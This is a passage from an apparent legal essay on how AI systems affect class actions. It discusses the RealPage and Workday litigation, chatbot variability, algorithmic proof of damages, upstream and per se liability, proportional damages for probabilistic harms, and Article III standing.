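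Wilf-Townsend's main real-world example is RealPage, a company whose software suggests rents to landlords. Landlords used to keep records by hand and phone competitors to check prices. By 2020, they were using RealPage's software to manage 19.7 million apartments. Renters sued, alleging that landlords had colluded by handing their pricing to a shared system. The defendants answered that the software only recommended prices, which each landlord could accept or reject. The renters replied that RealPage policed the recommendations so closely that landlords had little choice.

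If landlords often rejected the recommendations, a court might have to examine how each rent was set, much as in *Dukes*. If they almost always accepted them, the renters could point to a single course of conduct. Wilf-Townsend expects this dispute to recur wherever a company says that its AI only advises. MultiPlan, which helps health insurers set payments to doctors and hospitals, has already made a similar argument.

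The renters' case ended without a decision on this point. In October 2026, the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, defines the class as people who paid rent at a property licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. Renters therefore qualify even if the landlord ignored the software's recommendation for their apartment.

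That definition is just what we'd expect from the homogenizing effect, but the settling defendants had agreed to it. A judge who certifies a class only for settlement doesn't have to consider whether a trial of all the claims would be manageable, and many contested classes fail on that requirement. The governments' cases are even less relevant to grouping, because a government doesn't need class certification to sue. The District of Columbia's case is still going, although a judge has canceled its March 2027 trial date, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

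*Mobley v. Workday* is a better test, because the two sides still dispute whether the claims belong together. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He alleges that its AI disadvantages applicants because of their race, age or disability. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a group suit that people have to opt into. The claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Lin treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that either has or doesn't have that effect on applicants over 40.

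Workday objected that employers can turn its AI features on or off. Lin answered that the collective includes only people whom those features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. It would not include applicants to an employer that used Workday only to apply its own criteria, as it might use a spreadsheet. Workday also argued that the effects could vary between employers. Lin compared this to a national company whose promotion policy does more harm in some regions than in others. Plaintiffs in such a case can still use statistics to prove the overall effect.

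Lin's reasoning closely matches Wilf-Townsend's, but Lin applied a lenient standard. Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations, and meeting the standard only allowed other applicants to receive notice and join. He didn't have to show that common questions outweighed individual ones, which Rule 23 requires for most damages classes.

He and the other plaintiffs now face the stricter tests. On 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed their request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. It also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence the three challenged features scored most of the people who joined, that two different companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each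 customer configures them for itself. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday's point about missing evidence could be serious, because a class doesn't save much work if the court needs a separate inquiry to decide whether each person belongs. But Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up the score that one of those features gave an applicant. How hard it is to identify class members may depend mostly on how many of those records the plaintiffs have obtained.

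Another of Workday's arguments is about who should win. Workday says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If a careful study confirmed that the software made no difference, the applicants would all lose for the same reason, so the argument gives little reason to hear their claims separately. In *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, Salib accuses the *Dukes* majority of similarly confusing having a common question with being able to win on it.

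The differences between the features are harder to dismiss. The plaintiffs could ask for a separate class for each feature, but each class would still cover employers that use different settings. Workday's system is less uniform than the single algorithm in Wilf-Townsend's version of *Dukes*. A ruling on it would be the first good evidence of how much variation a judge will accept.

### Chatbots that treat each customer differently

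Wilf-Townsend illustrates the differentiating effect with a brokerage that used to offer a short list of investments and now has a chatbot that can recommend many more. The chatbot's advice depends on what the customer said earlier in the conversation. Developers also add randomness to language models, so two customers with similar finances and goals may get different recommendations. If customers sue for deception, a court may have to read each conversation to find out what the chatbot said.

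Wilf-Townsend cites a New York City chatbot that told a reporter for The Markup, a news site, that landlords had to accept housing vouchers. When ten of the reporter's colleagues asked the same question, it told all ten the opposite. Anyone suing over that advice would need to show which answer they got.

Wilf-Townsend warns against overstating the obstacle that varied chatbot answers pose to class certification. Human brokers also say different things to different clients, so replacing them with a chatbot may not make a class any harder to certify. AI creates a new obstacle only if it adds variation that matters to the legal claim. Suppose a brokerage told its chatbot to favor the firm's own funds, and a law prohibited such an instruction. All the customers could rely on that instruction as evidence, however different their conversations were. A claim that the chatbot had misstated the fees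 would be much harder to group.

Wilf-Townsend has less evidence for this effect than for the homogenizing one, since he supports it with a hypothetical brokerage rather than actual lawsuits. Chatbots also leave transcripts, which conversations with a human broker often don't. Having to read 100,000 transcripts one by one would once have ruled out a class action, but a court could now have another AI system sort them, if it trusted the results.

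### Using one algorithm to check another

Wilf-Townsend explores that possibility through a hypothetical called "Algorithmic Diagnosis." A company screens people for cancer with Algorithm A, which was negligently designed. Algorithm Z is an alternative that meets the professional standard of care. To win, a patient has to show that A misdiagnosed them, that Z would have diagnosed them correctly, and that the mistake injured them.

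In a single patient's case, the algorithms only add expense, because experts have to argue about both. But in a class action, the experts can argue once about whether Z is a fair comparison, and a computer can then run every patient's original data through it. Suppose A missed cancer in 10,000 people and Z would have caught 6,000 of those cases. The court could reject the other 4,000 claims without hearing a medical expert on each one. It would still have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped each of the 6,000 patients, which depends on the cancer and the available treatment.

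Judges may refuse even that much, because the Supreme Court has been wary of statistical proof in class actions. In *Dukes*, the plan was to decide the claims of a random sample of women and use the results for everyone else. Each of the others would have received the average award in the sample, reduced by the share of sampled claims that failed. The Court called this "Trial by Formula" and held that Wal-Mart was entitled to an individual decision on each employee's back pay.

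Courts had sometimes accepted such plans before. Salib describes a case against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former Philippine president, in which a jury heard 137 claims of torture, execution and disappearance and found 135 valid. The judge used those results to calculate a lump sum for the remaining victims.

The Supreme Court was more receptive in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), where workers wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not kept adequate records, so the workers relied on a study of the average time. The Court allowed the study because a worker suing alone could have used it. Wilf-Townsend thinks a patient suing alone could probably use Algorithm Z too, which would bring his hypothetical within *Tyson*. Z also improves on sampling and averages by giving a separate answer for each patient. But the Court relied on a rule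 for employers who fail to keep records, and a medical company with complete records could argue that *Tyson* doesn't apply to it.

Salib would give algorithms a much larger role. Under his 2022 proposal, a jury would decide a sample of claims, and a machine learning model trained on the evidence and verdicts would predict what the jury would have decided for every other class member. Salib thinks this could survive *Dukes* because he reads the decision as requiring accuracy about individuals, which sampling alone can't provide. In a weaker version of his proposal, either side could challenge the model's predictions.

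Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, agrees about the accuracy but doubts that the sample trials are always necessary. In *Personalized Class Actions*, his response to Salib, he suggests that a court hearing a pay discrimination case could use a formula to estimate what the employer pays men with the same job, experience and location as each woman. The court would then award her the difference between that estimate and her actual pay, so some women would receive a lot and others nothing. He concedes that a formula would be harder to write for toxic injuries and other claims that courts don't usually decide with statistics.

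The formula would also shift much of the dispute to which factors it should include. If it ignored differences between stores, it would repeat a weakness of the statistics in *Dukes*. If it compared women only with men of the same rank, it could hide discrimination in promotions. The parties could at least argue about those choices once for the whole class.

Ben-Shahar also questions why a defendant that pays the right total should care so much about how accurately the money is divided among class members. Without a class, most members would recover nothing, which is usually a bigger error than an inaccurate division.

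Algorithm Z is easier to defend than Salib's model because it repeats a medical test and leaves the verdict to the jury, while his model would replace most of the jury's decisions. AI's great improvement since 2022 strengthens his proposal if he is right that *Dukes* was about accuracy, but better models won't help if the decision gives defendants a right to have people judge each claim.

### Moving liability upstream

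Legislatures can decide whether differences among a chatbot's conversations matter legally, even though they can't control how much the conversations vary. For example, they can attach liability to a system's training or design rather than to a particular use or output. Wilf-Townsend illustrates the difference with the copyright suits against AI companies, where some claims concern the copying of protected works to train a model and others concern outputs that reproduce those works.

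The training claims are easier to group. The main individual question is whether the company used a given person's work, and a searchable copy of the training data may answer that quickly. Lawyers could also define the class around a known collection that the company admits using. Output claims require more work because models reproduce some texts much more readily than others, and a court may have to compare each output with the original. It may also matter whether a user deliberately got around the safeguards.

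*Bartz v. Anthropic* supports this prediction, although the successful claim concerned how Anthropic acquired books, an even earlier step than training. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on the books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. He then certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in two pirate libraries that Anthropic had downloaded. He left out a third collection, Books3, because its poorer records made the works harder to identify. He certified the class before the settlement and over Anthropic's opposition, so the case is stronger evidence about whether claims can be grouped than the RealPage deal.

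The size of the payout is much less relevant to grouping. Another judge gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, and Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected arguments that it was too small. But the share of books claimed shows how well the class definition worked in practice. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. Owners could check a list of titles to see whether they qualified, and the size of the payment gave them a good reason to check.

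*Bartz* also shows that upstream claims carry a risk for plaintiffs. If Alsup had certified a class on the training claim before ruling on it, every class member who did not opt out would have lost along with the three authors who sued.

Upstream liability has other drawbacks. A developer may be unable to foresee or prevent what thousands of customers do with a general-purpose tool, and might respond by withholding useful products. Customers may also take less care if someone else pays for their mistakes. Holding developers liable only if they knew or should have known of the danger would reduce the first problem. The Federal Trade Commission included such a condition in 2024, when it sought comment on making companies liable for supplying tools that others use to impersonate businesses or officials. Upstream rules also make it easier to decide for a whole group whether there was a wrong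 than how much damage it did. Everyone scored by a biased hiring model can rely on the same proof of bias, but they may have lost very different amounts, or nothing.

Colorado's 2024 AI statute is Wilf-Townsend's clearest example of upstream liability in legislation. It required developers of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. But the statute didn't allow private suits, so it couldn't show whether judges would group claims against developers.

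### Liability without proof of an outcome

A legislature can go further and make a company liable just for using a prohibited tool on someone. Wilf-Townsend calls this per se liability, and his main example is *Baker v. CVS*, the case about an AI-scored video interview. Massachusetts prohibits employers from making applicants take a lie detector test, and HireVue's interview software allegedly assessed applicants' honesty. If that made it a lie detector, CVS would owe damages to every applicant who took the interview, including any it hired. A court would not need to ask what score a person received or whether a fair system would have given a better one.

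Suits over biometric privacy work similarly. Under an Illinois statute, a company can be liable for collecting someone's face or voice data without the required consent, even if it never uses the data to make a decision. Wilf-Townsend suggests similar rules for fake intimate images and for political misinformation that AI targets at individuals, where harm may be obvious or very hard to prove.

The published 2024 decision in *Baker* doesn't show that a judge would certify a class for per se claims, even though they look ideal for one, because it was about whether the applicant could sue. Federal courts may also reject class members who suffered no real injury, and an arbitration clause can block per se claims as easily as any others.

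The biggest drawback is that damages can far exceed the harm. Almost every hiring model has some bias, and a rule that made any bias unlawful could require a company to pay millions of applicants because its software mistreated a few hundred. Fixed damages also add up quickly in copyright law, where owners of registered works can claim between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending on how serious the infringement was, without proving any loss. For 482,000 books, the total would be about $360 million to $72 billion, which gives a defendant a strong reason to settle even if it has a good defense.

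Illinois faced this problem after its supreme court ruled in 2023 that a company could commit a new violation of the state's biometric statute with every scan. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 employees. In 2024, the legislature limited each person to a single recovery.

Small fixed payments avoid such totals but can shortchange the people who suffered most. Under the theory in *Baker*, an applicant who lost a job because of the software would receive the same $500 as one who got the job.

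## Can a group win when no member can prove a claim?

Class actions normally combine claims that people could have won alone if they could have afforded to sue. Wilf-Townsend thinks AI will also cause harms that no individual could prove, even with unlimited money for lawyers and experts. In what he calls a probabilistic wrong, statistics show that a group was harmed, but nobody can tell which members were. In what he calls an aggregate wrong, a company's conduct is wrongful only if a court adds together its effects on many people. He suggests that in both situations the law could hold the company liable to the group and leave enforcement to class actions.

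### Harm that nobody can trace to a person

In Wilf-Townsend's "Biased Content Moderation" example, a video platform screens uploads with a machine learning tool. Black creators sue, and the evidence shows that the tool rejects their videos about 20% more often than similar videos by other people. If it had treated everyone alike, it would have rejected 100 of their videos for every 120 it did reject, so bias accounts for about one in six of the rejections. Nobody can identify which rejections those are.

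Running the videos through a fair algorithm may not show what a fair system would have done with each one. Developers can build many models that perform equally well overall and treat racial groups alike, yet produce different results for a particular video. If one fair model accepts it and another rejects it, there is no single right answer. The cancer-screening example was easier because doctors eventually learn whether a patient was ill, though two good algorithms could produce different results for some patients too.

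The "Self-Dealing Chatbot" example adds randomness. A brokerage that must act in its customers' best interests uses a chatbot that recommends the firm's most profitable products too often. Even an honest chatbot would recommend those products to some people. The brokerage's chatbot also varies its answers, so it could steer the same customer to a costly product on one run and away from it on the next.

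The first example is loosely based on a real case that ended long before anyone could gather such statistics. In *Newman v. Google LLC* (2023), Black and Hispanic creators alleged that YouTube had broken a promise to apply its content rules "to everyone equally." The federal judge thought it plausible in general that YouTube's algorithm discriminated by race, but he dismissed the case because the creators hadn't alleged enough facts to suggest that it had discriminated against them. They relied mainly on a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones, supposedly by white users. But large corporations had posted 26 of the unrestricted videos, and many of the pairs had little in common. This was the creators' sixth attempt, and the judge didn't let them try again.

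The judge also observed that a few well-matched videos might show only that the algorithm makes mistakes. To distinguish bias from error, creators would need data on many videos. The platform has that data, and creators usually can't demand it until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. A new way of calculating damages wouldn't help them at that stage, but mandatory audits might if the law made the results public.

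After an earlier ruling in the case, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, raised a more basic objection in *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging YouTube Engaged in Racially Biased Content Moderation*. He argued that plaintiffs can't prove bias because nobody knows what unbiased moderation looks like. Wilf-Townsend's example requires only a fair comparison of rejection rates, not a correct answer for every video. But the two sides would still have to argue over which videos count as similar.

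### Paying everyone a share

In Wilf-Townsend's chatbot example, an acceptable chatbot would have recommended the costly products to 4,000 customers, but the firm's chatbot recommended them to 5,000. Each of the 5,000 therefore has a 20% chance of being among the 1,000 whom the firm wrongly steered. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so if the 5,000 sued individually, they would all lose and the firm would pay nothing.

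Wilf-Townsend suggests calculating the damages for 1,000 people and dividing the total among all 5,000. He doesn't give a loss per customer, but suppose each loss was $1,000. Each customer would receive $200, and the firm would pay $1 million, the same as the harm it caused. If the law instead let everyone recover in full, through per se liability or a presumption that bias caused every loss, the firm would pay $5 million.

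In general, if *B* people would have bought the product anyway, *E* more bought it because of the bias, and each of those *E* people lost *L*, each buyer receives *L* × *E*/(*B* + *E*) and the firm pays *L* × *E*. The ordinary rule can also make the firm pay too much. If the chatbot had wrongly steered 5,000 people, in addition to the 4,000 who would have bought anyway, each of the 9,000 would have a 56% chance of being a victim. A court that accepted the statistics as sufficient proof would make the firm pay $9 million for $5 million of harm.

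The idea comes from litigation over toxic chemicals. Scientists may be able to show that a product caused 20% of the cancers in a population without knowing which ones. In 1984, David Rosenberg proposed in the *Harvard Law Review* that courts award damages in proportion to the probability of causation. In a 2022 essay, Alexandra Lahav called the problem "chancy causation," meaning causation that can be attributed only as a matter of probability.

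Lahav reports that judges have mostly declined to adopt Rosenberg's proposal on their own authority. They have sometimes accepted a related idea when the uncertainty is about the defendant. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES recover from its manufacturers according to market share, because the women couldn't identify which company had made the pills their mothers took. Those women knew that DES had injured them, though, while the brokerage's customers don't know whether they were injured.

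The proportional approach also depends heavily on the baseline. If an acceptable chatbot would have steered 4,200 people instead of 4,000, the number of victims falls from 1,000 to 800, so a 5% increase in the baseline cuts the damages by 20%. The firm's experts would have good reason to argue for a higher baseline. Damages for small biases in large groups would be especially hard to estimate.

A court might improve on equal shares by running each customer's details through the biased chatbot and a fair one many times. If the biased chatbot recommended the costly product in 60% of runs and the fair one in 30%, that customer's chance of being a victim would be about half, which would justify $500 instead of $200. For some customers, the chance might be high enough to prove an ordinary claim. But the advice depended on the whole conversation, which nobody could replay exactly.

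### Books that matter only together

Wilf-Townsend illustrates aggregate wrongs with the "Minor Authors' Guild," a group of authors who have each written one unsuccessful book. A company trained a language model on all their books. In the example, the Guild's members have already established that this was unlawful, which the authors who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* failed to do. The Guild's members now want the company's profits under the law of unjust enrichment, which makes a wrongdoer give up gains that came from the wrong.

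The company shows that leaving out any one author's book would have made no difference to the model or its revenue, while the authors show that leaving out all of their books would have made the model too poor to sell. Both are right, because the model learned patterns that appear in many books. Since no profit is attributable to any single author's book, each author's claim is worth nothing, and 100,000 such claims add up to zero, even though the company would have made no profit without the books as a group.

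A class action doesn't solve this, because it is a way of hearing claims that members already have. Rule 23 lets courts order some relief, such as an injunction, for a group as a whole without examining every member's situation. But even then the named plaintiffs need valid claims of their own, and no author in the Guild has one. Wilf-Townsend concludes that either a legislature would have to create a new kind of liability or judges would have to stretch unjust enrichment, which developed from flexible principles of fairness.

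American law has some precedent for adding up weak claims, but usually those of one plaintiff. Porat and Posner, in *Aggregation and Law*, write that courts generally won't combine two claims that each allege too little misconduct to justify a remedy, even if the two together would, though they find many exceptions to this rule. Lahav's closest example is a person who gets cancer from several chemical exposures, none of which would have caused it alone. The Guild reverses that situation, with one wrongdoer and many plaintiffs.

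The Guild's theory has a problem that Wilf-Townsend doesn't address. Suppose the company made $50 million and couldn't have sold the model without the Guild's books. News articles and computer code might each have been just as necessary. Each group of contributors could then claim the whole $50 million by the same reasoning. Lawyers could also enlarge a group until removing its work would have ruined the model. A workable law would have to divide the profit among all the contributors, including the company's own engineers, instead of basing a group's award on what would have happened without its work.

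The problem may not matter to authors who can claim fixed copyright damages instead. The theory would be more useful for unregistered works or in privacy law, where one person's data may be worth almost nothing but a company can draw valuable inferences from the data of millions.

### Can a federal court pay people who lost nothing?

The most obvious objection to proportional damages is that they go mostly to people who weren't harmed. Of the $1 million in the chatbot example, $800,000 would go to customers who would have bought the product anyway. The 1,000 victims would share $200,000 and recover a fifth of their losses. Wilf-Townsend concedes this but thinks it may be better than paying nobody, and the firm would still pay for all the harm it caused.

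The firm therefore can't object that including uninjured customers makes it pay too much. The American Antitrust Institute made a similar point about price-fixing classes, where economists usually estimate the damage to the whole group and uninjured members don't change the total. It distinguished these from some cases with fixed statutory damages, where each extra member can increase the total.

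The constitutional objection is much harder to answer in federal court. Article III limits federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court interprets this as requiring a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly labeled thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Considers Whether Federal Courts May Certify Class Actions* (2025) explains that the Court allowed damages for inaccurate files only to people whose misleading information the company had sent to other businesses. The rest had suffered no concrete injury, even if the company had broken the law in handling their files.

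Under *TransUnion*, a federal court can't pay the 4,000 customers who lost nothing. It may not be able to pay the other 1,000 either, because none of them can show that they lost anything. The Supreme Court has shown no sign of abandoning the *TransUnion* test, which it applied again in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) when it let construction of the White House ballroom continue.

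The customers could argue that receiving advice from a disloyal adviser is itself an injury, whatever they would have bought otherwise. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the Supreme Court accepted that an unlawful vote-counting process can injure a candidate who wins. But the Court relied on a candidate's special interest in a fair election, and the suit challenged a rule instead of seeking compensation. An order to fix the chatbot would be easier to get than damages, because only one plaintiff needs standing to seek an injunction.

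People with repeated dealings also have a stronger case. If each rejected video has a one-in-six chance of having been rejected because of bias, and the chances are independent, a creator with ten rejections has an 84% chance of having suffered bias at least once. Courts often refuse to combine probabilities this way. Porat and Posner give the example of a plaintiff with two independent claims, each 40% likely to be valid. There is a 64% chance that at least one is valid, but the plaintiff will usually lose both.

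A current case about the diabetes drug Actos raises a similar issue. Insurers and other payers accuse Takeda and Eli Lilly of hiding the drug's link to bladder cancer. According to Fierce Pharma's *Massive class action seeking RICO penalties against Takeda, Lilly presses forward*, Lilly complained that the appeals court had accepted a general model of likely harm instead of proof that each member was injured. The payers replied in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the class had no uninjured members. That claim is more believable about insurers that paid for many prescriptions than about customers who each had one conversation with a chatbot.

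### Classes with uninjured members

In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court left open whether a court may certify a class that includes uninjured people, so long as they aren't paid in the end. It took up that question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, a suit brought by blind patients who couldn't use the check-in kiosks at a chain of medical laboratories. Labcorp argued that many class members had never wanted to use a kiosk.

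Wilf-Townsend and two other law professors supported the patients in *Amicus Brief of Legal Historians and Scholars of Representative Litigation* (Garrett, Marcus and Wilf-Townsend, 2025). They argued that courts had for centuries first settled the questions that everyone shared and then decided who was entitled to what. When the crews of privately owned warships sued for their share of captured prizes, for example, the court determined the crew's total before a court officer sorted out each sailor's claim.

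The Court dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering the question. Howe (2025), in *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification standards*, explains that the trial judge had approved two versions of the class and Labcorp had appealed only the narrower one, which left out people who didn't know about the kiosks or didn't want to use them. Only Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented. He would have barred damages classes with uninjured members. According to DLA Piper (2025), he also warned that potential damages of about $500 million a year could force a company to settle.

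The Court declined to consider the question again in March 2026, when it refused to hear the Actos case (Claims Journal, 2026), so the answer still depends on where people sue. The federal appeals court for several Midwestern states requires a class to be defined so that everyone in it has standing. Some other appeals courts allow a class to include more than a handful of uninjured members.

Even a victory for the patients in *Labcorp* would have done little to remedy probabilistic wrongs. The patients argued that a class could include uninjured people if the court had a practical way to identify those people before paying anyone. The history in the scholars' brief also assumes a second stage in which members prove their individual claims. Wilf-Townsend's proposal is for cases where courts cannot sort members in this way.

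### What new legislation could change

Judges can't introduce proportional damages just by interpreting Rule 23 generously. The Supreme Court writes that rule under the Rules Enabling Act, which bars procedural rules from changing substantive rights (they may not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right"), so a customer who would recover nothing alone can't gain a right to $200 by joining a class. In *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, Salib lists this limit among the Court's reasons for rejecting sample trials in *Dukes*.

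A legislature can remove this obstacle because the limit applies to procedural rules, not to statutes that create new rights. It could give every customer who received a biased recommendation a right to a proportionate share of the group's loss. A customer suing alone would then also be entitled to $200, so the class action would only make that right affordable to enforce. A statute could also give each author a share of the profits from a whole body of training data. Either law would still have to give the company a fair chance to contest the total, since due process limits legislatures too.

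Legislatures also have some say in whether to pay people who lost nothing. They could decide that deterrence justifies it, or send the money to a related cause instead, as some class settlements already do. But Congress can't make a federal court award damages to someone without a concrete injury. The Guild's authors might meet this requirement more easily than the brokerage's customers, since the company copied every author's book.

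State courts offer a way around the federal standing requirement because Article III doesn't bind them, though some states have similar rules. Companies can often move large class actions to federal court, but a federal judge who finds that nobody has standing normally has to send the case back to state court. Wilf-Townsend also mentions qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the recovery. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such a person can rely on the government's injury. A legislature could use that model to make the brokerage pay the full $1 million without anyone having to decide which customers it had harmed.
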